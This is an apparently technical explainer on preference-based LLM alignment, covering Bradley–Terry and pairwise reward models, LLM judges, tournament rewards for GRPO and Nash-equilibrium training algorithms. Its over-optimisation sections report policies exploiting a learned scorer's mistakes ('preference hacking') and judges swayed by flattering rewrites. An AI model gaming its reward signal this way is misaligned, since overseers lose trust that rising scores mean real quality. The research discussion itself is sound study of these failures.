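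But Bradley–Terry can go wrong without any cycle. The absence of cycles guarantees that some set of scores agrees with every majority, but fitting a Bradley–Terry model may not find it. Suppose the annotators divide as follows:

- 50% rank A first, B second and C third
- 5% rank A first, C second and B third
- 45% rank B first, C second and A third

A beats B 55% of the time and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. The majorities give the order A, B, C, so A is a Condorcet winner and the equilibrium policy always writes A. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, however, the fitted scores follow the order of the average win rates, which are 0.70 for B and 0.55 for A because B beats C so often. The reward model therefore scores B highest and predicts that A would beat B only 39% of the time, so without a KL penalty the policy trained on it always writes B. Some people would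 call B the better answer because 95% of annotators rank it first or second, but most annotators prefer A to B.

As with the cyclic population, the result depends on which pairs the developers collect. If they collect only A–B and B–C, the model ranks A first but predicts that A beats C 96% of the time instead of 55%.

The judge in *JEV versus LLMs* was also more consistent about which option it preferred than about how often it preferred it. In 98% of the tested triples where A usually beat B and B usually beat C, A also usually beat C. The strong condition, which Bradley–Terry requires, held in only 80%.

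## What do learned reward models do, and when is a pairwise model used instead?

During training, a policy generates new responses that no person has compared, so developers need a model that predicts which ones people would prefer. The model can score each response separately, as the reward model in RLHF does, or compare two at a time. Careful tests find low rates of cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A), which suggests that scoring responses separately often loses little accuracy, but there are other reasons to compare them directly.

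### Where training uses a learned scorer

In RLHF, the reward model supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. It can also improve a language model's answers without any training, through best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Reward models can also label data for DPO. Developers sample several responses to a prompt from the current policy, score them, and treat the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.

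In NLHF, the payoff is the scorer's estimate of the probability that the policy's response beats the opponent's. Apart from the effect of the KL penalty, the training method of Munos and colleagues makes the policy's response more likely when this estimate is above one half and less likely when it is below.

Most game-based methods still depend on a learned scorer or an LLM judge, although papers often present them as an alternative to reward models. For example, Huang and colleagues ran self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), a game-based method, with three scorers, including an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. With the Bradley–Terry model, the length-controlled win rate of a 9-billion-parameter policy on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 38.4% to 48.8%. A more elaborate scorer, combined with a modified algorithm, raised it to 52.2%, so the ordinary reward model achieved about three quarters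 of that gain.

Munos and colleagues also describe a version with no learned model, in which a person compares each new pair as soon as the policy generates it. This would be very expensive. For example, one experiment in *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to compare every pair among eight responses to each prompt. With 16 prompts per step and 600 steps, that is about 269,000 comparisons in the first pass through the data. At around a dollar each, human labels would cost about $269,000, and training would have to wait for them at every step. The original form of DPO, however, avoids a separate scorer.

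### Scalar models, pairwise models and LLM judges

A scalar reward model takes a prompt and one response and outputs a score. It runs eight times to compare eight responses, and the difference between the scores in each of the 28 pairs determines the probability that one response is preferred to the other.

A pairwise preference model reads the prompt and both responses together. Munos and colleagues built one by instructing a language model to act as an expert rater and say which of two summaries was better. They converted one of its outputs to a number between 0 and 1 and trained the model to minimise

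−log P_θ(y_w ≻ y_l|x)

where P_θ is the model's estimate and y_w is the summary that the labeller chose. The reward model's loss has the same form, but there the probability has to come from a difference between two scores. A pairwise model can give each pair any probability, so it can represent a cycle.

Munos and colleagues trained a reward model and a pairwise model, each with 3 billion parameters, on the same 92,820 comparisons. At its best, the pairwise model agreed with human choices on about 78% of test pairs, compared with 76% for the reward model. This is a small advantage on a single task, and the result doesn't show whether cyclic preferences contributed to it.

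An LLM judge answers the same kind of question but needs no training on preference data. The pairwise model of Munos and colleagues was an LLM judge before they trained it. Developers can give a judge a list of criteria, called a rubric, and change it by editing the prompt. A judge can also score one response at a time, so it can replace a scalar reward model.

| Design | Input | Training | Runs needed to compare 8 responses |
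|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Prompt and one response | Fit score differences to recorded choices | 8 |
| Pairwise preference model | Prompt and two responses | Fit a probability to recorded choices | 28, or 56 in both orders |
| LLM judge comparing pairs | Prompt, two responses and often a rubric | None required | 28, or 56 in both orders |

The difference in the number of model runs grows quickly as responses are added. Choosing the best of 64 responses takes 64 runs of a scalar model, but comparing every pair takes 2,016 runs of a pairwise model.

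Pairwise comparison is also more sensitive to small differences, including irrelevant ones. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two answers an LLM judge preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewrite reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences and 9% of preferences based on separate scores. Since the questions were open-ended, some rewrites may have been improvements. In a more controlled test, both answers followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. Judges scoring the answers separately gave them the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, while judges comparing them as a pair declared a tie in 2% to 7%.

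The separate scores were right in that test because the answers were equal in quality. But a judge that gives most good answers the same score will also miss small improvements, which training has to detect once a policy is already good. A pairwise model is therefore most useful when there are only a few candidates of similar quality. Separate scores are better when there are many candidates or when a persuasive style is a serious concern.

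### Representing cycles without comparing every pair

The General Preference Model is a compromise between the two designs. Like a scalar model, it reads one response at a time, but it outputs a vector v(y), a list of numbers, instead of a single score. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the probability of preferring y to y' is

P(y ≻ y'|x) = σ(v(y)ᵀ W v(y'))

where W is a skew-symmetric matrix, so swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the result. Comparing eight responses takes eight runs of the network, followed by some cheap arithmetic for each pair.

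In the simplest version, each vector is a point on a circle, and the quantity inside σ is proportional to the sine of the angle from y to y'. If A is at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, the angles from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A are all 120°. The sine of 120° is 0.87, and σ(0.87) is about 0.70, so each response beats the next 70% of the time.

But no fourth response on the circle can beat the other three. One response beats another only if it is less than half a turn behind it. Responses that form a cycle are spread around the whole circle, so no position is less than half a turn behind all of them. Huang and colleagues prove that extra dimensions help, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is still some cycle in which no single response can beat every member.

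Their solution is to add an ordinary score:

P(y ≻ y'|x) = σ(r(y) − r(y') + v(y)ᵀ W v(y'))

The vectors' fixed length limits the cyclic term, so a response with a large enough lead in r beats every member of a cycle. A theorem from game theory justifies this form by showing that any such preference pattern splits into a transitive part, made of score differences, and a cyclic part that averages to zero over all opponents.

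In the 45/30/25 population, A's advantage over B is 0.85 in log-odds, B's over C is 1.10, and C's over A is 0.20. If the three responses have equal weight, the transitive scores are 0.22 for A, 0.08 for B and −0.30 for C. Subtracting the differences between these scores from the original advantages leaves a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 0.72 in log-odds. The scores rank the responses in the same order as the fitted reward model did, and the cyclic part is what that model could not represent.

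Huang and colleagues tested the hybrid on their constructed cycles with a fourth, dominant response. Accuracy rose from 50% to about 75%, paused, and then rose towards 100%. Three of the six pairs involve the dominant response, and a model that gets these right but guesses on the other three scores 75%, which would explain the pause. The hybrid reached 75% sooner than a four-dimensional General Preference Model and finished with higher accuracy. A two-dimensional General Preference Model failed to learn the cycles.

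The hybrids' advantage on ordinary data is harder to interpret. On RewardBench 2, the Llama hybrid led Bradley–Terry by only 0.85 points. A hybrid built on a 2-billion-parameter model scored 57.6%, compared with 55.9% for Bradley–Terry and 56.4% for the best General Preference Model. One version of the Llama hybrid improved by 0.58 points when Huang and colleagues removed the fixed vector length, a constraint in their theoretical argument. Such design details matter almost as much as the cyclic term, so the hybrids' lead is weak evidence that natural preferences contain useful cycles.

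The trained vectors also did not average to zero, so the part meant to capture cyclic preferences had probably learned some of the ordinary ranking. Its size therefore does not measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

### Why reward scores depend on the comparisons

The fitted scores for the 45/30/25 population depended on which pairs annotators compared. Munos and colleagues prove that if a fitted Bradley–Terry model gets any pair's probability wrong, sampling the same responses in different proportions will produce different scores.

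This matters when developers alternate between training a policy and collecting new comparisons of its responses. In the same population, equal sampling ranks A first and C last. Suppose the policy trained on those scores now writes A 90% of the time, and B and C 5% of the time each. If developers refit the reward model on new pairs from this policy, C scores 0.10 higher than A, and B scores 0.73 lower than A. C has moved from last to first, although nobody's preferences have changed, because nearly all of its comparisons are now with A, which it beats 55% of the time. Maximising the new reward would move the policy to C, and the next round of data could move it again.

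An ideal pairwise model avoids this problem. For B against C, it predicts the share of people who prefer B, however often that pair appears in the data. Munos and colleagues argue that developers can therefore keep a pairwise model between rounds and update it with new data, whereas they would have to relearn a reward model.

The advantage is smaller with finite data. Suppose developers collect 1,850 comparisons from the same 90/5/5 policy, leaving out pairs of identical responses. About 900 would be A–B, 900 would be A–C and only 50 would be B–C. The margin of error would be about three percentage points for the A–B estimate but about 12 for the B–C estimate. Language models rarely write the same long response twice, which makes the problem worse. A pairwise model has to generalise from similar pairs, so its accuracy still depends on which pairs are in the data, as Munos and colleagues acknowledge.

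Errors in these estimates can change the equilibrium. In the 45/30/25 population, C beats A 55% of the time. If a model estimated 60%, the equilibrium probability of B would rise from 0.10 to 0.18. If it estimated 49%, A would appear to be a Condorcet winner and the policy would always write A.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, show when such errors are harmless. If one response is a Condorcet winner, the game still selects it as long as the learned model gets the direction of every majority right and gives each response a probability of one half against itself, even if its other probabilities are inaccurate. This result is most useful when preferences are clear, because the direction is hardest to get right for close pairs.

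### Position bias and antisymmetry

The game assumes that P(y ≻ y'|x) and P(y' ≻ y|x) add up to one, a property that Munos and colleagues call antisymmetry. Scalar reward models and the General Preference Model always have this property, because swapping the responses reverses the sign of the argument of σ. A network that takes the two responses as input in order is not guaranteed to have it.

Suppose a judge gives y an 80% chance of winning when y comes first, and gives y' a 60% chance when y' comes first. The two probabilities add up to 140%. If the software always puts the policy's response first, both players can appear to win more than half the time, the game no longer has a constant sum, and even two identical responses would not tie.

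The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results. In this example, y gets 80% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, so it averages 60%, while y' averages 40%. The probabilities again add up to one. Averaging restores antisymmetry, but it doubles the number of queries and doesn't remove biases that are the same in both orders, such as a preference for longer answers.

Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, use a stricter method to train models for role-play. They divide each group of responses into random pairs, have a judge compare each pair in both orders, and discard the pair if the verdict changes. They also give longer winners a smaller reward, to discourage padding. Discarding inconsistent verdicts also removes close pairs, as the filter in the tests for cycles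 does. If every pair for a prompt is inconsistent, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

### Tournaments as rewards

Several methods from 2026 use comparisons within a group of responses as the reward for reinforcement learning. They build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy generates several responses to a prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

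Standardisation can magnify small scoring errors. Suppose a judge gives four equally good answers scores of 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86. After standardisation, they become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, the same values that scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 would give. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the underlying problem discriminative collapse. In an example from their training, a judge's scores for the same response varied between repeated evaluations about as much as scores varied between different responses.

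The most direct alternative is to compare every pair and reward each response with its share of wins. This share estimates P(y ≻ π), the probability of beating another response from the current policy π, which is also the payoff in self-play. But a group of N responses needs N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a cheaper tournament. The one they chose works as follows:

1. The policy writes one response by always choosing the most probable next token, and the others by random sampling.
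2. A judge compares each random sample with that first response, which produces a provisional ranking.
3. The responses enter a knockout tournament, where the highest-ranked plays the lowest-ranked and so on.
4. Each response receives a reward between 0 and 1 according to its final position, with average scores separating those eliminated in the same round.

This takes 2N − 2 comparisons, so eight responses need 14 instead of 28. The judge compares each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. On travel-planning tasks, the resulting model won 32.5% of comparisons with answers from strong commercial models, almost the same as the 32.9% from comparing every pair. A double-elimination tournament with random initial pairings and a similar number of comparisons reached 30.2%. The model before reinforcement learning scored 16.4%.

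With 16 responses per prompt, ArenaRL reached 41.8%, while GRPO, which scored each response separately, reached 16.4%. This gap probably overstates the benefit of comparing responses. ArenaRL's judge evaluated the model's reasoning and tool use as well as its answer, while GRPO's judge scored only the answer. One of the two judges in the final evaluation was also the training judge. On research tasks, the reported win rates were 64.3% for ArenaRL and 25.2% for GRPO, but these count only valid answers, and the GRPO model produced valid answers to only 17 of the 100 tasks.

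Yang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving nearly all methods the same judge, data and number of responses. Their judge runs a tournament, applying a rubric to groups of two or four responses. Winners earn a point and advance to the next round. The software repeats the tournament with new random groups, then converts the points to rewards. A tournament of eight responses in pairs takes seven comparisons, so running it three times takes 21.

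After the first pass through the data, the tournament with three repeats scored 52.3 on a research benchmark, compared with 46.3 for comparing every pair and an average of 39.0 for five methods that used separate scores. Training took 68 hours, which was less than the 89 hours for every pair but more than the 11 hours for separate scores.

After the second pass, the best tournament reached 55.1. The strongest alternative was GDPO, which uses a separate score for each rubric item, and it was 4.38 points behind. The abstract gives this lead as 4.52 points, but that is the lead over comparing every pair. Yang and colleagues also tried ten tournament settings, with one training run each. The settings averaged 51.8, only 1.1 points above GDPO, and four of them scored below it.

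The better evidence comes from a judge that was not used in training. After the first pass, this judge gave the four tournament versions it assessed scores between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for comparing every pair and 33.5 for the best method with separate scores. The gains were smaller on a medical benchmark, where tournaments scored 51.1 to 52.5 and the best method with separate scores reached 50.6. Comparisons within a group seem to help, but it is not clear that a tournament is better than comparing every pair, because Yang and colleagues found a large advantage for tournaments and Zhang and colleagues found a slight disadvantage.

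### Over-optimisation

A policy can learn to exploit a scorer's mistakes. Over-optimisation is the result: the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls.

Best-of-n sampling shows how this begins. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus a random error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. On average, the highest-scoring of 16 responses scores about 2.5 points above the mean, but its quality is only about 1.25 points above the mean. The score exaggerates the improvement, but quality still rises. For quality to fall, very large errors have to be more common than very high quality. This can happen if the policy discovers an unfamiliar kind of response that the scorer wrongly rates highly.

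The classic measurements are from 2022, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and measured quality with the large one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, quality followed these curves:

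- Best-of-n sampling: d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. The "true" quality was also a model's score, so these curves do not show exactly when human judges would notice a decline.

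Some more recent results from Yang and colleagues look like over-optimisation. When the judge gave each response a single overall score, ordinary GRPO raised the benchmark result from 32.1 to 38.6 after 600 steps, but it was back at 32.1 by step 1,100. There was only one run, and some other training failure could have caused the decline.

At step 600, the model used as the training judge ranked GRPO with separate scores for each rubric item first among the five separate-score methods, but a new judge ranked it last. This suggests that the policy had learned what the training judge rewarded, some of which the new judge did not rate highly.

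### Do pairwise payoffs avoid the problem?

Munos and colleagues suggest that optimising preferences directly could help prevent a language model from exploiting a learned reward. This is plausible because a win probability has an upper limit, so a single response with an extremely high score cannot dominate the average.

But the limit doesn't protect against a response that wins when it should lose. If a pairwise model wrongly gives one response a majority against every other, that response is a Condorcet winner in the learned game, and the unpenalised equilibrium policy always produces it. Playing against an opponent doesn't reveal the mistake, because the same model judges every comparison. The guarantee that no policy beats the equilibrium more than half the time then applies only to the model's preferences, not people's.

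Experiments give little sign that pairwise methods are immune. In the summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues, a self-play policy beat the RLHF policy 74.1% of the time according to the training preference model, with the KL penalty included. When Google's much larger PaLM 2 judged the summaries, the self-play policy won only 48.9% of the time. The penalty may explain part of the difference, but the training model clearly rated the self-play policy more favourably than PaLM 2 did. Tournament rewards can also deteriorate with more training. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the version that led after the first pass fell from 52.3 to 47.8 after the second.

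Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking" in another policy, which they trained only to beat the starting model. PaLM 2 preferred the RLHF policy to this one 85% of the time. However, this policy also scored lowest of all the trained policies against the starting model under the training objective. If it had successfully exploited the preference model, it should have scored highest on that measure, so poor optimisation is at least as likely an explanation.

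## How can the equilibrium be computed?

A little algebra gives the equilibrium for the three responses of the 45/30/25 population, and linear programming can handle a few thousand responses. Both methods need a complete table of win probabilities, which can't be built for everything a language model could write. Researchers therefore use algorithms that start from some policy and improve it step by step. They usually prove that an algorithm works in a simplified setting, with one prompt, a finite list of responses, known win probabilities and a policy that can give each response any probability.

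The two-player game is symmetric, so if both players start from the same policy and follow the same rule, their policies stay identical after every update. One learner playing against a copy of itself can therefore replace two separate learners, which halves the number of language models in memory.

### Multiplicative weights

The simplest self-play rule makes a response more likely if it does well against the current policy:

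π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the values are divided by their total to make the probabilities add up to one. The learning rate η sets the size of each step. Game theorists call this rule multiplicative weights, or online mirror descent. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) derives it by maximising the win rate against the current policy, minus 1/η times the KL divergence from that policy. This is the RLHF objective with a win rate as the reward and the current policy as the reference, so its exact solution has the same form as the RLHF solution.

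In the 45/30/25 population, if the policy starts by giving A, B and C probability 1/3 each, their win rates against it are 0.55, 0.517 and 0.433. With η = 1, the exponentials of these win rates are 1.733, 1.676 and 1.542, and dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.350, 0.339 and 0.311.

C has become less likely, although its share at the equilibrium is 0.40. C does badly at first because it loses to B 75% of the time and B is still common. Its win rate rises above one half only when A is more than five times as likely as B. The later updates therefore go round in a circle:

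1. A grows and B shrinks, until A is more than five times as likely as B.
2. C then starts to grow, because it beats A.
3. Once C is more than four times as likely as B, A starts to shrink.
4. Once C is more than 0.8 times as likely as A, B grows again, and its growth eventually makes C shrink.

Near the equilibrium, the policy takes about 90 updates to complete a full circuit with η = 1. It also drifts outwards, as its KL divergence from the equilibrium rises from 0.1553 to 0.1565 in the first update and keeps rising. Each increase equals the logarithm of the average of exp(η × margin) under the current policy, where a response's margin is its win rate minus one half. That logarithm cannot be negative because the margins average zero. A smaller η slows the drift but does not reverse it.

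### Average and last-iterate convergence

The average of all the policies so far does approach the equilibrium, because the errors on opposite sides of the circle cancel. Zhang and colleagues measure the remaining error by the duality gap, the total that the two players could gain by switching strategies. They prove that after T updates, with a suitable η, the average policy has a gap of at most

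4√D / √T

where D is the largest possible KL divergence from the starting policy. With three responses and a uniform start, D is log 3 ≈ 1.1, and the bound guarantees a gap of 0.02, which caps any opponent's win rate at 51%, after about 44,000 updates.

To use the average policy, developers would have to keep every past model and choose one at random to respond to each prompt. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 versions would need 16 terabytes. A service would also need all of them ready to run. Averaging the parameters instead gives a single model, and Munos and colleagues try this in a variant called Nash-EMA. But a network with averaged parameters does not generally produce the average of the past models' probabilities.

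Last-iterate convergence avoids the problem because the current policy itself approaches the equilibrium. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) groups self-play methods by the kind of convergence their theory provides, and prefers last-iterate convergence for this reason.

### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues obtained last-iterate convergence by changing the opponent. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, looks for the equilibrium of the regularised game, in which each player pays β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. (They write τ for β.) Each update has three steps:

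1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy: π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ).
2. Find each response's win rate against this mixture, P(y ≻ π_mix).
3. Set the new policy to π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_mix)).

The mixture is geometric, meaning it averages log-probabilities. It is a single distribution, so the algorithm needs only the current and reference policies, not the versions in between. Pulling both the policy and its opponent towards the fixed reference policy damps the rotation.

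For the 45/30/25 population with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the recommended learning rate starts at 10 and then falls. The first update gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.49, 0.35 and 0.15. In the second update, the reference policy has a weight of two thirds in the mixture, so the mixture is about 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26. The win rates of A, B and C against this mixture are 0.556, 0.488 and 0.432, and with η = 6.67 the new policy is about 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. The regularised equilibrium is 0.51, 0.24 and 0.25.

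The proof of convergence rests on one inequality. If K_t is the KL divergence between the regularised equilibrium and the current policy, then

K_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ηβ) · K_t + 2η²

The first term shrinks the distance and the second adds an error. With a constant learning rate the two balance, and the guarantee stops improving at a distance of 2η/β. With η_t = 2/(β(t + 2)), the error shrinks as well, and after T updates

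K_T ≤ 8 / (β²(T + 1))

A stronger penalty makes convergence faster but moves the target further from the original equilibrium. Under the bound, guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 takes about 80,000 updates with β = 0.1 and about 8 million with β = 0.01. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 also reduces the best opponent's win rate against the regularised equilibrium from 53.6% to 50.3%. The bound describes the worst case, and in this example the distance falls to 0.015 after only four updates. The bound does not depend on the number of possible responses, which is unusual and useful for language models.

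### Moving the reference policy

One way to reach the original equilibrium is to solve a series of regularised games. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) call the reference policy a magnet because it attracts the current policy. Their method, MPO, keeps the magnet fixed while the current policy approaches the regularised equilibrium, then makes that policy the new magnet and repeats. *COMAL* (2024) uses the same idea, replacing the reference policy when the current policy can make no further progress against it.

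If η is small enough, each update with the magnet fixed shrinks the policy's distance from the regularised equilibrium by a factor of at least 1 + ηβ. This exponential decrease is called linear convergence. Wang and colleagues also prove that each regularised equilibrium is closer to the original equilibrium than the one before.

The table follows the first four rounds for the 45/30/25 population with β = 0.1, assuming that each regularised game is solved exactly.

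| Round | A | B | C | KL divergence from the original equilibrium | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.155 | 55.0% |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.091 | 53.6% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.054 | 51.5% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.038 | 51.2% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.028 | 51.6% |

The policy now spirals inwards to 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. The divergence falls in every round, but the best opponent's win rate rises slightly in the fourth, so a developer who watched only win rates might think training had gone wrong.

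The penalty still makes each game easy to solve but no longer keeps the policy close to the original model, which was one reason for adding it. It is also hard to tell when a language model has reached a regularised equilibrium, so Wang and colleagues move the magnet after a set number of updates.

### Looking ahead

Multiplicative weights spirals outwards because each update responds to where the opponent is now, while the opponent is also moving. Extragradient methods correct for this by taking a trial step first. In the version by Zhou and colleagues, called EGPO, each update works as follows:

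1. Compute the win rates against the current policy and take a trial step, with the usual pull towards the reference policy.
2. Compute the win rates against the trial policy.
3. Go back to the policy from before the trial step and update it using the second set of win rates.

Zhou and colleagues prove that each update multiplies the distance from the regularised equilibrium by 1 − ηβ. For the three-response example with β = 0.1, this guarantees a distance of 0.01 after about 130 updates, whereas the Nash-MD bound requires 80,000. If the win rates are noisy estimates, the distance shrinks at the same rate but stops at a level proportional to the noise variance. With a small enough β, the policy also gets within any chosen gap ε of the original equilibrium, in a number of updates roughly proportional to 1/ε.

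These guarantees require η to be below about 1/(2n), where n is the number of possible responses. For 100-token responses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, n is 10⁵⁰⁰, so the theorem gives no useful estimate of how long training a language model would take. Simulations provide better evidence for the method. EGPO's advantage over the other methods was largest at β = 0.01, the weakest penalty Zhou and colleagues tested. With stronger penalties, ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game did about as well, without the trial step.

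Optimistic methods get a similar benefit from only one new set of win rates per update. They use the previous set to predict where the game is heading:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · [2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1})])

If a response's win rate has just fallen, the formula uses an even lower value. Near the equilibrium of the 45/30/25 game with η = 1, each ordinary update increases the distance from the equilibrium by about 0.25%, while each optimistic update reduces it by about 0.25%.

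Zhang and colleagues use this rule in their algorithm, ONPO, and prove that the average policy's gap falls in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T. In the three-response example, guaranteeing a gap of 0.02 takes a little over 200 updates instead of 44,000. However, their practical version outputs the last policy, which the theorem does not cover.

In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved a last-iterate guarantee for the same update, which they call optimistic multiplicative weights. After an initial period, the policy converges linearly to the original equilibrium without a penalty or reference policy. Their proof assumes that some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability.

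The 45/30/25 game meets this condition, but a real prompt almost certainly does not, because every response would have to win exactly half the time against the equilibrium policy, and gibberish will not. The condition also fails when there is a Condorcet winner, because the equilibrium policy then always produces that response. Even when the condition holds, the initial period can be very long, since the bound on its length grows with the inverse sixth power of the smallest equilibrium probability. When Chen and colleagues tested the method on games with 10 and 100 responses, it kept improving after the regularised methods had stalled at a level set by their penalty. The team lacked the resources to test it on a large language model.

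### Policies with shared parameters

Most of these proofs assume that an algorithm can change the probability of one response without affecting the others, apart from the final rescaling. This assumption fails for a neural network, because the probabilities of all its responses depend on the same parameters. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies policies with shared parameters and proves that simple self-play converges if the penalty is strong enough. In the paper's simulations with weak penalties, however, the policy sometimes got worse during training.

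The remedy is a second penalty, for moving away from the previous round's final policy. In each round, the learner approximately solves the game with both penalties, and the resulting policy becomes the reference point for the second penalty in the next round. The extra penalty keeps each round stable even if β is small. Unlike in MPO, the original reference policy stays fixed, so the method converges only to the regularised equilibrium. The proof still assumes technical conditions on the network that nobody has verified for a large language model.

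The table compares the guarantees. "Exponential" means that the error shrinks by a constant factor per update or round.

| Method | Which policy converges | Which equilibrium | How the error falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Average | Original | 1/√T |
| ONPO | Average | Original | 1/T |
| Nash-MD | Last | Regularised | 1/T |
| Proximal point | Last | Regularised | Exponential |
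| EGPO | Last | Regularised, or close to the original if β is small | Exponential for a fixed β |
| MPO and COMAL | Last | Original | Exponential within each regularised game |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Last | Original, if some equilibrium uses every response | Exponential after an initial period |

It is less clear how fast MPO approaches the original equilibrium across its rounds. Zhou and colleagues say it eventually converges but give no rate, while Chen and colleagues say it reaches a gap of δ in about 1/δ² updates.

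### Learning the preferences during training

All these guarantees assume the win probabilities are known. In online training, the learner has to learn them by requesting comparisons, normally between responses sampled from its current policy. If an important response is very rare under that policy, the learner may never sample it.

INPO is a standard iterative method that samples from the current policy, collects comparisons and makes an approximate mirror-descent update. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a game in which the number of samples INPO needs provably grows exponentially with 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.02, INPO can draw more than 30,000 samples and still have at least an even chance of making no substantial progress. With β = 0.01, the number of samples rises to about 9 billion.

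A response can be common at the regularised equilibrium but almost impossible to find by sampling from the reference policy, because the equilibrium multiplies each reference probability by exp(P(y ≻ π*)/β). With β = 0.01, a 25-point lead in win rate multiplies a response's odds against its rival by e²⁵, or about 70 billion. The constructed game is a worst case, and a reference model that already writes good answers fairly often would not have this problem.

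Nan and colleagues remove the exponential cost by searching deliberately. Their algorithm, ENPO, adds a second policy called the explorer, and each round has three steps:

1. Sample pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer, then estimate how often each response beats the current policy.
2. Fit the next policy to these estimates, with an extra term that keeps it close to the current one.
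3. Choose a new explorer that samples where the new policy could still differ most from some alternative, given how little the existing data say about that difference.

The third step focuses comparisons on possible opponents that the data have not yet ruled out. This matters more in a game than in reward maximisation because the guarantee must hold against opponents the learner has never played.

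ENPO's total error over T rounds grows roughly as √T, with no exponential factor in 1/β. But the version in the theorem uses about t³ comparisons in round t, or about 26 million over 100 rounds, and choosing the explorer requires a search over all the policies under consideration. ENPO outputs either a random mixture of the policies or the one with the smallest gap, so the theorem does not guarantee last-iterate convergence. A variant, BENPO, reduces the growth of the total error to log T, but it has to solve a complete game in every round.

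Even good exploration leaves some error in the estimated preferences, and an error of a few points can change the equilibrium when majorities are narrow. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the opponent choose both its policy and the win probabilities, which must stay within a set distance of the estimates. The learner then maximises its worst-case win rate. This problem is hard to solve directly, so the paper replaces it with an approximate game between four players. The algorithm converges only on average, at a rate of 1/√T, so handling uncertain preferences again requires averaging over past policies.

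## How are these methods run on a large language model?

For three responses, a multiplicative-weights update takes a few lines of arithmetic. Taking logarithms shows why it is harder for a language model:

log[π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)] = η · P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t

The left side is the change in the log-probability of response y, and Z_t is the normalising constant. Developers cannot compute Z_t or the win rate P(y ≻ π_t) exactly, because Z_t is a sum over every possible response and the win rate is an average over every response the current policy might write as the opponent. They also cannot set a response's probability directly, so they adjust the network's parameters to move its probabilities towards the targets.

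### Nash-MD-PG

Munos and colleagues avoid Z_t by taking many small steps instead of jumping to the new policy. Nash-MD-PG is their policy-gradient version of Nash-MD. At each step the current policy writes y, an opponent writes y', and a preference model compares the two. The parameters then move in the direction

∇ log π(y|x) · [P(y ≻ y'|x) − 1/2 − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

The gradient ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction that makes y more likely, and the number in brackets sets the size and sign of the step. It has three parts:

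- P(y ≻ y'|x) is the result of a single comparison. It is a noisy estimate of the win rate, but it is right on average because y' comes from the opponent.
- The 1/2 is what a response scores against itself. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates less noisy.
- The last term is the KL penalty, with strength β.

Suppose y has a win probability of 0.8 and β is 0.1. If y is as likely as it was under the reference policy, the bracket is 0.3 and the step makes y more likely. If training has already made y about 55 times as likely, the log ratio is 4, the bracket is −0.1, and the step makes y less likely.

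As in Nash-MD, the opponent is a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies. An exact mixture over whole responses would need its own normalising constant, so the software approximates it by mixing the probabilities of each next token. The mixing weight is a free setting that ranges from zero, where the model plays against itself, to one, where it plays against the reference policy. Weights between 0.125 and 0.375 worked best in the summarisation experiment.

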